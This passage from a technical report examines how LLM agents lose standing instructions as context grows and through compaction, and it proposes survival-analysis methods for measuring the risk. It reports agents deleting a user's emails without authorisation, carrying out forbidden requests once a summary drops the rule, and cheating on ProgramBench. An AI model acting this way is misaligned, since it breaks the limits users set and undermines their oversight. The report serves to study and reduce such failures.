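A simple way to handle current-status data is to use the share of runs at each check that have already had a violation. This share may fall by chance from one check to the next, say from 35% to 30%, although the true share can't decrease. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm corrects this by replacing the two shares with their average, which is 32.5% if the groups are the same size. *Misclassification of current status data* describes this algorithm as the basis of the standard estimate.

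### What Gamage's "safe turn depth" measures

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports the largest test of this kind for standing instructions, with 4,416 scripted debugging conversations across 12 models. Each conversation led up to a request for a long report at turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25. The main analysis scores each conversation only on that report, so the results for different turns come from different conversations.

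A model's "safe turn depth" is the turn at which its compliance with a ban on bullet points falls to 50%, estimated by linear interpolation between neighbouring tested turns. Mistral Large 3 followed the ban in 53% of reports at turn 10 and 37% at turn 13, so its estimated safe turn depth is 10.6.

The median first violation comes no later than the safe turn depth and could come much earlier. If a model uses bullet points at turn 8 but avoids them at turn 10, Gamage's measure counts the conversation as compliant at turn 10. The share of conversations with no violations so far therefore can't exceed the share that comply at a given turn. Earlier violations also stay in the conversation, where the model may imitate them, so the compliance rate at turn 16 does not show the hazard for a conversation that is still clean.

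The name is also misleading, because half of the reports at a "safe" depth break the rule. The measure is supposed to come from trials in which the harness added 20 extra tool descriptions to the context. In those trials, Mistral Large 3 followed the ban only 50% of the time at turn 5. Qwen 3.5 has a stated safe depth of 7.1 turns, but that figure matches the trials without the extra descriptions. In the trials with them, Qwen 3.5 never followed the ban in more than 13% of reports. Nemotron 120B has a stated safe depth of more than 25 turns, although its compliance with the ban never exceeded 43% in the trials with extra descriptions.

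Gamage recommends restating the rules before the safe turn depth and ending sessions at that depth. For an important rule, an operator would want to act well before half of the outputs break it. Gamage's program checked every reply from turn 3 onwards, and the data are public. Other researchers could use the records for the four models with results for each rule to find when the first violations occurred and estimate true survival curves.

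## Testing whether longer context raises the risk

If the risk of a violation rises as the context grows, an operator can lower it by keeping sessions short or restating the rules. Several studies have tested whether the risk rises by checking how often models follow a rule that stays in the context while other text accumulates. (A harness can also lose a rule when it summarises the conversation, which needs separate tests.) Most of these studies report the share of compliant answers at each turn, which doesn't give the hazard of a first violation or show whether compliance declines within each run.

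### Chatbots over 50 turns

Canaverde and colleagues collected 1,446 rules from real conversations with chatbots, such as "Don't use any pronouns." They kept only rules that models usually broke unless someone stated them. A language model then wrote 50 everyday questions for each of 200 invented users. Seven versions of the test used the same questions but introduced the rules at different times, making 1,400 conversations in total. An answer counted as accurate if it satisfied every rule in force at that turn.

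| Rules in the conversation | Average fall in accuracy, turn 1 to turn 50 | Fall for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One from the start | 26% | Up to 12% |
| Three from the start | 38% | 25% |
| One from the start, two more added at intervals | 63% | 40% |
| Added and replaced at random | 27% | 9% |

The paper's abstract gives smaller declines, of more than 11%, 40% and 9%. The last two figures match the best model's results. Ten of the 11 models were open-weight, some of them very small, so the averages probably overstate the decline in leading models.

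The 63% also mixes two effects. The model could break only one rule at turn 1 but three at turn 50. If a model always followed each rule 80% of the time, independently of the others, its accuracy would fall from 80% to 51% just because it had more rules to follow. A fairer comparison is between conversations at the same turn with the same number of rules. After the third rule was added, accuracy was lower in conversations that received the rules one by one than in those that had all three from the start. Adding rules gradually therefore seems to make them harder to follow.

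In another version, a new rule replaced the previous one every ten turns. Accuracy returned to roughly its first-turn level at turns 11, 21, 31 and 41, so a long conversation did not stop models from following a newly stated rule. But accuracy then often fell faster than it had after the first turn, so the age of the rule and the length of the conversation may both affect how well models follow it.

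One weakness is that when a conversation outgrew a model's context, the software dropped the oldest text, which could include a rule from turn 1. The random version largely avoids this problem because every rule in force came from the previous 15 turns. Its average fall of 27% is therefore better evidence that performance declines even when the rule is still in context, although later turns probably had more rules in force than the first turn.

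### Bans and requirements

Gamage tested whether models stop following bans sooner than requirements. At turn 2 of each debugging conversation, the model read a file with five bans and three requirements, all about formatting. Between turns 5 and 16, Mistral Large 3's compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 73% to 33%, while it included a required incident number in every report. Gamage concludes that models follow bans less as a conversation goes on but keep following requirements.

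The results for individual rules are less clear. The table shows compliance at turns 5 and 25 for the three models whose decline is recorded in detail.

| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Nemotron 120B | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bullet points | 73% → 20% | 77% → 63% | 60% → 10% |
| No code blocks | 100% → 53% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 93% |
| No headers | 100% → 87% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| No first person | 100% → 97% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 93% |
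| Never use "however" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 100% |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% → 100% | 57% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% → 100% | 37% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| End with an audit mark | 100% → 100% | 43% → 87% | 47% → 33% |

Each figure comes from 30 reports, so a result of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about 33% to 67%. Most of the decline is in one ban. Nemotron and Qwen almost always followed four of the five bans. Nemotron often broke all three requirements early on but followed them better later. A fourth model, Gemma 4 31B, broke a ban in only 2 of 363 conversations.

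Results across the wider set of 12 models are also mixed. Between turns 5 and 25, the share of reports with at least one violation rose in seven models, fell in three and stayed the same in two. In Llama 3.3 70B it rose from 3% to 47%. GPT-4o-mini broke at least one rule in every report, so its results can't show whether length made a difference.

Other evidence suggests that bans aren't generally weaker than requirements. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) summarises an experiment by Mittal in which models had to follow formatting rules while doing a second, harder task. Compliance fell by 2–21%, with the largest drop for requirements that applied at the end of an answer and hardly any for bans. The experiment added a task rather than lengthening the conversation, so it doesn't directly contradict Gamage, but a tester shouldn't assume that every ban fades faster than every requirement.

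The distinction can be unclear because some rules both require and ban something. Examples are the instruction in Gamage's file to use numbered lists instead of bullet points, and "Ask before you delete anything." A practical way to classify a rule is by how an agent breaks it. The deletion rule counts as a ban because an agent breaks it by deleting a file without permission, while a rule that is broken by leaving out an incident number counts as a requirement.

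### Tokens and turns in the same experiment

About half of Gamage's trials included 20 extra tool descriptions, all for cloud computing, which raised the average context at turn 5 from about 2,600 tokens to 12,600 without adding any turns. In a regression on 4,004 trials, the number of tokens predicted failure but the turn number did not.

The result was different for Mistral Large 3, where the extra descriptions clearly lowered compliance with the bullet-point ban only at turn 5. From turn 10 onwards they made little difference, but compliance kept falling.

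| Turn | Without extra tools | With extra tools |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 50% |
| 10 | 53% | 53% |
| 13 | 37% | 37% |
| 16 | 33% | 43% |
| 20 | 27% | 33% |
| 25 | 20% | 20% |

By contrast, the extra descriptions lowered Qwen 3.5's compliance at every turn tested. A single coefficient for tokens across all models does not show this difference.

The content of the added text also matters. Gamage ran trials on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B with neutral monitoring tools in place of the cloud tools. The neutral descriptions were somewhat longer, but they accounted for only 38% of the extra failures in Gemini and none in Llama. Token count may therefore have predicted failure partly because it was correlated with the presence of the cloud tools. Neither model had detailed results for each rule, so these trials don't explain the decline in Mistral Large 3.

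### Coding sessions and a deployed agent

McMillan's 5.6% fall in the odds of compliance per function is an average over very different tasks. The table shows the odds ratio for each additional function in the three longer tasks. The last column shows what an 80% compliance rate would become after 15 more functions if the ratio stayed constant.

| Task | Odds ratio per function | Compliance after 15 more functions |
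|---|---|---|
| Add a sign-in system | 1.005 | 81% |
| Reorganise a sidebar | 0.955 | 67% |
| Build an analytics dashboard | 0.831 | 20% |

The actual decline was uneven, so the last column is only an illustration. The average effect was in the same direction in a second codebase (odds ratio 0.934) and with Claude Opus 4.6 (0.971). These results make a fluke less likely, although McMillan found the pattern after seeing the data.

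Compliance stayed between 60% and 68% whatever the length of the instruction file, and the rule's position in the file had no detectable effect either. Compliance was 68% with the rule at the top of a 250-line file and 62% with it at the bottom, a difference that was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A position effect of up to about 6 points remains possible. These results are compatible with a decline during the session, because Claude Code loads the file at the start, before the agent's own work accumulates.

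Each new function also added tokens and tool calls, and often involved a different kind of file, so McMillan's sessions can't show which of these lowered compliance.

The same problem affects the best evidence from real users. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) analysed transcripts of a GPT-4o agent that guided people through four sessions of career planning. In the larger of two studies, with transcripts from 122 participants, the system prompt limited replies to one or two sentences. The agent kept to the limit in 82% of replies early in a session and 62% after the fifteenth turn.

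The sessions differed in difficulty as well as length. The agent did worst in the third session, where it had to collect three concrete steps with four details each. Replies after turn 15 also come only from sessions that lasted that long, which may have been the harder ones. A fair test would compare replies to the same kind of request early and late in sessions of similar difficulty.

Even at the early rate, with 18% of replies exceeding the limit, only 37% of sessions would be free of violations after five replies if each reply were independent. For an operator who can't tolerate any violation, these early failures matter more than the later decline in compliance.

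Other instructions had no visible effect even at the start. The prompt told the agent to ask "gently challenging" questions, but only 1.2% of its turns contained a challenge. In the smaller study, whose prompt did not ask for challenges, 1.1% did. The two studies had different participants, and human coders often disagreed about what counted as a challenge, but both rates were very low. A tester can't measure how compliance with an instruction fades if the agent never followed it.

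### A test with no decline

*Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (Ma and Liu, 2025) found no loss in a much longer test. The researchers gave models 12 facts and rules at the start, such as a project's code name or an instruction never to reveal a key. Each later message contained 400–800 words of irrelevant or misleading text and asked for a summary or an answer that depended on the original items. GPT-4o retained all 12 items through about 140 turns, when the researchers stopped the test, and a DeepSeek model did so through 200.

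The result shows that length alone doesn't necessarily make a model lose information. But it's weak evidence about standing instructions, because most of the task was recall, and each request prompted the model to look for the original items. The models also often restated the facts in their answers, which put new copies near the end of the context. An agent that must remember to ask before its first deletion at step 200 has no such prompt and no recent copy of the instruction.

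Ma and Liu also assumed that the whole conversation fitted into DeepSeek's context, but they did not report checking this. At 400–800 words per message, the user's messages alone total 80,000–160,000 words over 200 turns. If the oldest messages dropped out of the context, the model may have relied on its own restatements.

### Less attention to the rule

Gamage hypothesises that the rule competes with more text for the model's attention as the conversation grows, until it has too little influence to override the model's usual behaviour. The 2024 study of drifting chatbots measured falling attention to the system prompt, but Gamage could not observe attention in commercial models.

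The benefit of restating rules supports the idea that longer context raises the risk. Kutomanov reports on the MMMT-IF experiment, in which users gave models formatting rules during conversations about images that lasted up to 20 turns. Repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised compliance by 22 points on average. Compliance rose even though the earlier answers remained in the context, so copying past mistakes can't explain the whole decline in that test.

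Distance from the rule doesn't explain everything, though. In Canaverde and colleagues' test, accuracy was lower when rules arrived one by one than when they were given together at the start, even though the rules that arrived one by one were closer to the end of the conversation. In Gamage's padding trials, longer, neutral tool descriptions did less harm than shorter ones about cloud computing. If dilution is responsible, text that resembles the agent's work seems to weaken the rule's effect more than other text does.

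It's also unlikely that models can't find the rule. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models for individual facts in an invented reference book. Accuracy stayed at 98–100% for books of up to about 64,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens it dropped to 38% for Claude Haiku in one text format, but Gamage's conversations were much shorter, peaking at about 35,000 tokens. The comparison is indirect because the two studies mostly used different models, but it suggests that a model may be able to quote a rule when asked and still fail to apply it unprompted.

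### Copying earlier lapses

Language models tend to continue patterns already in their context, so one reply with bullet points can make bullet points more likely in the next. The same tendency could help a model keep following a requirement, because every reply that begins with "STATUS:" is another example of the right format. Nemotron's improvement on all three requirements fits this explanation. Rules introduced late are also harder to follow, which fits because the context already contains answers written without them.

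Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, found a similar pattern in agents' choice of tools. Lee called a tool "off-canonical" for a task if it was not among the tools that most successful runs by other model families used. The analysis covered 35,045 pairs of consecutive tool calls, on tasks where the same model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. After an off-canonical call, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off-canonical too. The overall rate was about 18%. Lee compared calls within the same run, so stable differences between runs don't explain the result.

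Lee calls this self-reinforcing deviation, but the data don't prove that one call caused the next. An agent that starts an unusual side job, such as converting a file, may need the same tool several times in a row. Using an unexpected tool also doesn't break a rule, so the study makes self-reinforcement plausible for agents but doesn't show that one violation leads to another.

Any such effect seems limited, at least for code comments, because agents in McMillan's sessions often added the comment again after first omitting it.

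Survival analysis can help test whether violations become more common in longer contexts because the agent copies its own earlier ones. Before the first violation in a run, the agent has none of its own to copy. If the chance of a violation at each opportunity rises among runs with no violations so far, something else must contribute, possibly diluted attention, harder work, or examples of the forbidden behaviour in the user's messages and tool results. If only the rate of later violations rises, it becomes more plausible that the agent is copying its earlier violations.

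A direct experiment would edit the history. Gamage proposes testing models late in a conversation after replacing their earlier replies with ones that follow every rule. A fuller version would use four histories:

- a short history in which every reply follows the rule
- a short history with several violations
- a long history in which every reply follows the rule
- a long history with the same number of violations

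If the model breaks the rule more often after the long clean history than after the short clean one, something other than copying its own lapses is causing the increase. If it breaks the rule more often after histories with violations than after clean ones of the same length, copying contributes. The edited replies should be about as long as the originals, to keep the number of tokens roughly the same.

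### Too many rules at once

The number of rules can also grow during a session, as users add corrections and the agent opens more instruction files. Eliav tested the effect of this number by asking models to write a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules that a program could check. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20 and 24% with 40. With 80 rules, none of the five models followed every rule in more than 2% of essays.

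Some of this fall is expected because each extra rule is another chance to fail. If Sonnet 5 had followed each of 40 rules as reliably as each of 10, and its errors had been independent, about 0.94^4, or 77%, of essays would still have been perfect. Only 24% were, which suggests that it also followed each rule less reliably. The types of rule don't seem to explain this, because the five hardest rules applied to every essay and the added ones only required or banned particular words.

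Kutomanov separated the number of rules from other kinds of load more carefully. GPT-4o mini had to replace words in a meaningless text using a list of rules, each covering one word. Kutomanov varied the number of rules, the length of the text and the share of words that needed replacing, and a program checked 642,430 replacements. The model could handle about 37 or 38 rules at 95% accuracy, but only 18 or 19 when the share of words to replace was highest. Accuracy therefore depends on how often the rules apply as well as how many there are.

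These tests used single answers, so they are weak evidence of how quickly an agent loses track of rules over a long session. They do show that a tester who compares a short session with 5 rules and a long one with 40 can't attribute the difference to length. The effect of where the rules are placed can also differ between models. With 160 rules, Claude Haiku followed 6.6 percentage points more of them when they were in the user's message than in the system prompt, while Gemini Flash followed 8.7 points fewer.

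### Adding length, rules and task to the regression

The discrete-time regression can include all these features as covariates:

logit h(t) = α(t) + β₁ × tokens + β₂ × ban + β₃ × tokens × ban + β₄ × rules + task

Here, h(t) is the hazard per opportunity and α(t) describes how the hazard changes with the step number. "Tokens" is log₂(input tokens / 10,000) at that step, so it is 0 at 10,000 tokens and goes up by 1 each time the input doubles. "Ban" is 1 for a ban and 0 for a requirement, and "rules" is the number of rules in force. Each task has its own constant.

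The data need one row for each opportunity to follow a rule in each run, up to the first violation of that rule. For example, if an agent has to ask before deleting anything and begin each report with the date, each deletion is an opportunity to follow the first rule and each report is an opportunity to follow the second.

| Rule | Step | Input tokens | Tokens covariate | Ban | Rules in force | First violation |
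|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before deleting | 12 | 10,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Date each report | 20 | 20,000 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Ask before deleting | 47 | 40,000 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Date each report | 60 | 80,000 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The deletion rule has no rows after step 47, but the run still provides rows for the date rule. Rows for different rules can now come from the same run and may be correlated, but a bootstrap that resamples whole tasks already accounts for this.

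The interaction term, tokens × ban, allows length to affect bans and requirements differently. Suppose the regression gives β₁ = 0.1 and β₃ = 0.3. Each doubling of the context then multiplies the odds of breaking a requirement by e^0.1, or 1.11, and the odds of breaking a ban by e^0.4, or 1.49. Going from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens takes three doublings. At the same step and with everything else equal, that would raise a hazard of 2% to 2.7% for a requirement and 6.3% for a ban.

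McMillan's results show why fitting one slope to all tasks can mislead. With enough data, a tester can let the token effect differ by task. With less data, it's worth plotting each task separately before trusting the average.

A model with five tasks and a straight line for α(t) has ten coefficients. A rule of thumb is to have ten events per coefficient, so this model needs about 100 first violations. With fewer, a tester should drop terms or test one rule at a time. Adding a covariate for the number of tokens since the rule was last stated would help separate the effect of an old rule from that of a long context, but only if some runs restate the rule or introduce it late.

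### Varying turns and tokens independently

No regression can separate the effect of turns from the effect of tokens if the two always grow in proportion. Suppose every turn adds 2,000 tokens and the log odds of a violation rise by 0.03 per turn. A model in which turns have no effect and each thousand tokens adds 0.015 would fit the data equally well. Putting tokens on a logarithmic scale doesn't solve this. The regression would then produce two separate estimates, but only because the analyst had assumed differently shaped curves for turns and tokens.

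In ordinary logs the two are closely related but not identical. If their correlation is 0.95, the standard error of each effect is about 3.2 times what it would be with no correlation, so a tester needs roughly ten times as much data for the same precision. A designed experiment needs less data. The table gives the average number of tokens per turn in four kinds of run.

| | 20,000 tokens in total | 80,000 tokens in total |
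|---|---|---|
| 10 turns | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| 40 turns | 500 | 2,000 |

The tester can reach these totals by adjusting the length of files and tool results, with compaction switched off. Each run should have the same rules and final task, with a single deletion at the end. The agent then has no earlier chance to break the deletion rule, so it can't copy its own violations.

If the violation rate is 4% in both 20,000-token groups and 8% in both 80,000-token groups, more tokens raise the risk and more turns do not. If the rate is 4% in both 10-turn groups and 8% in both 40-turn groups, more turns raise the risk and more tokens do not. Detecting a difference of that size with 80% probability takes about 550 runs on each side of the comparison, or 275 in each of the four groups, if the runs are independent.

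The content of the added text could also affect the results, so it needs its own control. Gamage's padding trials suggest repeating the long runs with neutral text and with task-related text. Neither should contain examples of the forbidden act, such as a log in which another agent deletes files without asking.

The remedy would depend on the results. If additional tokens raise the risk regardless of content, the harness can shorten tool results. If only related text raises it, the harness can load fewer tool descriptions at once. If the number of turns matters more, the operator can test whether restating the rule after a set number of turns lowers the risk.

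## Measuring what compaction does to the risk

Compaction shortens the context, which should help an agent follow its rules if long contexts make it more likely to break them. But compaction can also remove a rule. To find out which effect is stronger, a tester has to know when the harness wrote each summary and what the summary contains.

### How a rule disappears while the task survives

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that harnesses usually compact when the context reaches 90–95% of the window. Claude Code users can choose a lower trigger or start a compaction themselves, and Anthropic says the harness also compacts some idle conversations. Developers building their own agents on Anthropic's models can set a token limit or trigger compaction from their own code, according to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*. They can also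 replace the default summary prompt.

The harness then asks a model for a summary. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces two of the prompts in use. In one, Anthropic asks for anything that would help the model continue the task, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." The other, from the open-source assistant OpenClaw, has a fixed set of headings, including one for constraints and preferences. Anthropic's May 2026 list of what Claude Code's summaries keep had no separate entry for standing rules. It covered the user's requests and intent, technical concepts, files and code, errors and fixes, pending tasks and current work.

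Summaries are also very short. In Wang and colleagues' tests, 100,000 tokens of history typically became a few hundred. A model selecting what the next steps require will include the half-finished job, but it may leave out an instruction like "ask before you delete anything" because the job can continue without it.

Salle and colleagues point out that an agent can also recover much of the task by rereading its own files, but rereading them won't restore a rule that exists only in the conversation. They varied the compaction trigger from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens and found no measurable effect on task scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. A developer who watches only task scores could therefore miss the loss of a rule.

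### What Claude Code reloads

The main CLAUDE.md is not the only thing that Claude Code restores after compaction. The table combines Anthropic's descriptions from May and November 2026.

| Where the rule is | What happens after compaction |
|---|---|
| System prompt, main CLAUDE.md or memory | The harness loads it again. |
| A rule tied to particular file paths | It stays out until the agent works with a matching file again. |
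| A skill (instructions for one kind of task) that the agent has used | It returns, but the harness may cut off the end of a long skill or leave out the oldest ones. |
| An ordinary project file | The harness rereads up to five files, starting with the most recently modified. A file over 5,000 tokens returns only as a path. |
| A message from the user | It survives only if the summary includes it. |

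Anthropic advises users to move any rule that must persist into the main CLAUDE.md. Test results from one harness may be weak evidence about another, or even about a later version of the same one.

### Deletions from an inbox

Wang and colleagues gave an agent an inbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest which ones to delete, adding "don't act until I tell you to". The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025. Its deletion tool had no approval step. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it once, and a scripted user then sent a message such as "Keep going." None of the scripted messages authorised a deletion.

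| Stage | Sessions with an unauthorised deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the rule restated in the next message | 13 of 100 |

In one session, the summary left out the instruction to wait and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. The agent then deleted ten emails.

The 100 sessions are not independent, because Wang and colleagues ran the agent up to compaction only 20 times and continued each of the 20 summaries with five different messages. The zero before compaction therefore comes from 20 runs and is compatible with a risk of up to about 14%. No group continued past 100,000 tokens without compaction, so some of the increase from 0 to 30 could come from the extra work. An agent that has reviewed most of an inbox may be more likely to start deleting. The comparison between 30 and 13 is more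 reliable, because both groups continued from the same summaries and mailboxes and only the reminder differed.

The rule survived in the summaries behind 25 of the sessions. Of the other 75 sessions, 28 (37%) had a deletion, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%). The overall risk is the weighted average:

risk after compaction = 0.75 × 37% + 0.25 × 8% = 30%

A different summariser would change the weights, and a different agent or rule would change the two violation rates, so a tester should measure both the weights and the rates.

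### What agents do once the rule is gone

Chen's study gives better evidence that compaction itself causes violations, because the agents received the same forbidden request with and without compaction. Across seven models and nine rules, violations rose from zero to 30% of 189 runs after one compaction. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 but zero for GLM-5.1. When agents were given no rule, they carried out the request in 47% of runs, so compaction undid nearly two-thirds of the rules' effect.

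The increase was 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on emailing outsiders, and 6 points for rules against things like revealing a customer's social security number. Models often follow the second kind of rule without being given it. Losing a rule about deletions therefore matters most where the agent would otherwise delete freely.

The earlier violation rates, 0% when the summary included the rule and 38% when it didn't, include runs with text designed to make the summary omit the rule. The rates were similar in 81 runs labelled simply as compaction, where agents broke the rule in none of the 18 runs with it in the summary and 40% of the 63 without it. Chen also edited summaries directly, and GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it and in none after Chen put it back. GLM-5.1 also never broke the rule when it was visible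 in an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens, so the length of that history didn't cause the violations.

To compare the roles of the summarising and acting models, Chen paired three models in every combination. The table shows the violation rate over 15 runs for each pair.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
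| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Changing the summariser moved the average from 9% to 60%, while changing the agent moved it from 29% to 55%. The summariser mattered more, but Chen goes too far in concluding that the agent doesn't drive the result. When both agents used DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke the rules nearly three times as often as Claude.

In a separate test with three models and five company-specific rules, compaction caused no increase when the rule was in a system message that the harness preserved. The increase was 50 points for a rule in a user message, 45 for one in memory and 33 for one in a tool result. The memory result applies to harnesses that summarise memory along with the conversation, whereas Claude Code reloads it.

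Chen's compaction was deliberately severe. When the summary limit dropped from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. The 30% figure is therefore a poor forecast for a harness that writes long summaries.

### How often summaries drop a rule

Wang and colleagues built a larger test, CONPACT, to measure how often rules survive. They wrote 15 rules, such as "Don't open or read any file in the confidential folder", and placed each one in the first user message of 50 long histories in each of three settings. A model judge then checked whether the rule was in the summary. Its verdicts matched a human's on all 50 summaries used to check it. The table shows the share of rules that survived for some of the summarisers.

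| Summariser and prompt | Agent using tools | Online research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic's prompt | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 19% | 8% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompt with a heading for constraints | 36% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 54% | 26% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, prompt with a heading for constraints | 88% | 98% | 7% |

The paper's headline figure of 17% is a plain average over eight methods and three settings, with individual results from 0% to 98%. Two of the methods don't ask a model for a summary. One keeps the last five turns and the other deletes individual words, so neither had much chance of keeping a rule from the first message. GPT-5.4-mini's average is 50%, although its histories were 220,000 tokens long instead of 100,000. The 17% average describes the chosen mix of methods and shouldn't be used to predict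 the result for any particular harness.

The chat setting is also artificial. Each history joined about 128 separate conversations, and the rule appeared in the first. Most of the rules applied "for the rest of this session", but a summariser could reasonably treat each conversation as a separate session.

Salle and colleagues found much better retention in 44 real coding sessions between users and Claude Code. A model extracted 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction. According to one judge, 81% of them appeared in the next summary; a second judge put the figure at about 75%. Much of the gap between 17% and 81% comes from differences in what the studies counted and which summarisers they used.

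Over a third of the 269 constraints described features of the software. Summaries dropped only 6% of these, which is unsurprising because they are part of the task. They dropped 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone, the two groups closest to what this report calls standing instructions. Excluding the feature constraints lowers the overall share preserved from 81% to about 74%, so the difference in content explains only a small part of the gap.

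Realistic wording doesn't explain much either. Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people had written in GitHub issues, using the histories of agents that had worked on those issues. The best method, gpt-oss-120b with a heading for constraints, kept 29% of them. They did not include GPT-5.4-mini in that test.

The summariser probably accounts for more of the difference. Claude Code wrote the summaries in the real sessions, while most of Wang and colleagues' summarisers were smaller open-weight models. The timing of the rules may matter too, since users can add instructions throughout a session. When gpt-oss-120b summarised a tool-using agent's history with the constraints heading, it kept 36% of rules from the first user message, 57% from the middle one and 80% from the last. Halving the history to 50,000 tokens raised the figure for the first message to 59% but barely changed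 the figure for the last.

For a rule such as "don't touch the payroll folder" in Claude Code, a loss of around a third per compaction is a better starting estimate than 19% or 83%. The estimate comes from a small sample, and Salle and colleagues measured only the summaries in those sessions, not how often agents then broke the rules.

### Repeated compaction

A long run may go through many compactions. If each one kept the same share p of the remaining rules, and no rule returned, the share left after n compactions would be p^n. With p at 53%, about 4% of the rules would be left after five compactions.

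Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, found more than twice that. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeatedly compress 20 sets of agent instructions from public code projects, halving the text each time, with a prompt to keep every safety rule word for word. The first round removed 47% of the safety rules, and later rounds removed an average of about 34% of those remaining, leaving 10% after five rounds. One likely reason for the slower loss in later rounds is that the rules easiest to drop disappear first.

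The exact survival rate is uncertain. The paper's main results put the survival of rules after one round of compaction at 45–53% for four models, but its discussion of limitations gives 19–42%. The scoring program also cut off any text beyond the length limit, which may have removed some rules. Claude Code reloads files of this kind from disk, so the result is more relevant to rules in the conversation and to harnesses that don't reload such files.

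Salle and colleagues tracked three rules against cheating on ProgramBench, a test in which agents rebuild existing programs. The rules appeared once, in the first message. On average, 0.9 of the three were missing after the first compaction, 1.9 after the tenth and 2.7 after the thirtieth. The loss slowed over time. About one rule remained after ten compactions, whereas a constant loss at the initial rate would have left almost none. Rules went missing even though the summary prompt included an explicit instruction to list constraints that should persist.

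That average combines models with very different results. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries lacked 2.7 of the three rules on average, GPT-5.4's lacked 1.8 and Claude Opus 4.6's lacked 0.5. The figure for the thirtieth compaction can include only runs that had at least thirty. At the lowest trigger, the two GPT models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run. If they supplied most of the late summaries, the average would rise without any model's summaries getting worse. Plotting each model separately would show how much of the rise comes from worsening summaries.

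In Chen's study, the violation rate rose from 0% with no compaction to 78% after four rounds of it. The result is close to a worst case, because the rules in that test stayed in context after compaction only if the summaries included them.

### Compaction in the regression

The number of compactions and the presence of the rule both change during a run, so they need a value at every step. The discrete-time regression can include them directly:

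logit h(t) = α(t) + β₁ × compactions(t) + β₂ × missing(t) + task

Here, compactions(t) is the number of compactions before step t, and missing(t) is 1 if the rule is absent from the model's input at step t. The table shows the deletions in one run under the rule "ask before you delete anything", with compaction at 160,000 tokens.

| Step | Input tokens | Compactions | Rule missing | First violation |
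|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 70,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 130 | 150,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 145 | 12,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 260 | 140,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 275 | 12,000 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The first summary kept the rule, and the second dropped it. If a reminder restored the rule, the "missing" value would return to 0 while the number of compactions stayed the same.

Each row may contain only what was true before the agent acted. Labelling the whole run "compacted" would credit compaction with the clean steps that came before it, which is the same mistake as with the Academy Award winners.

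In Salle and colleagues' ProgramBench runs, the agents that cheated began before the first compaction, so they can't have started because the summaries lost the rules against cheating. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating could even contribute to the loss, if an agent that is already cheating is less likely to restate the rule in its summary. Ending each run's rows at the first violation keeps later summaries out of the analysis.

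### Why ordinary logs can mislead

Even with correct rows, runs that reach compaction without a violation tend to be the safer ones. Suppose half of 1,000 runs have a hazard of 0.1% per step and half have 1%, and every run without a violation after step 200 goes through a compaction that doubles its hazard. About 476 runs reach that point, 86% of them from the safer half. The average hazard is 0.39% per step before the compaction and 0.33% over the next 100 steps. A simple before-and-after comparison would show a lower risk after compaction, although compaction doubled the risk in every run that went through it.

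Compaction's effect is also hard to isolate because context length triggers it. Steps after a compaction come later in the run, when the agent may be doing different work, such as cleaning up files. An agent that keeps failing fills its context with error messages, so it compacts sooner. Adding the step number and the task to the regression helps, but if every run compacts at about the same step, there are no uncompacted runs to compare at later steps.

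The choice of covariates can also hide the effect. Suppose an agent deletes a file without asking 1% of the time when the rule is in its context and 10% of the time when it is missing, and that compaction drops the rule in 40% of runs. At the first deletion afterwards, the average risk is

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.6%

Compaction raised the risk from 1% to 4.6%, an odds ratio of about 4.8. But if the regression also includes "missing", the odds ratio for compaction is 1, because compaction raises the risk only by removing the rule. Someone who reads only that odds ratio would wrongly conclude that compaction is harmless.

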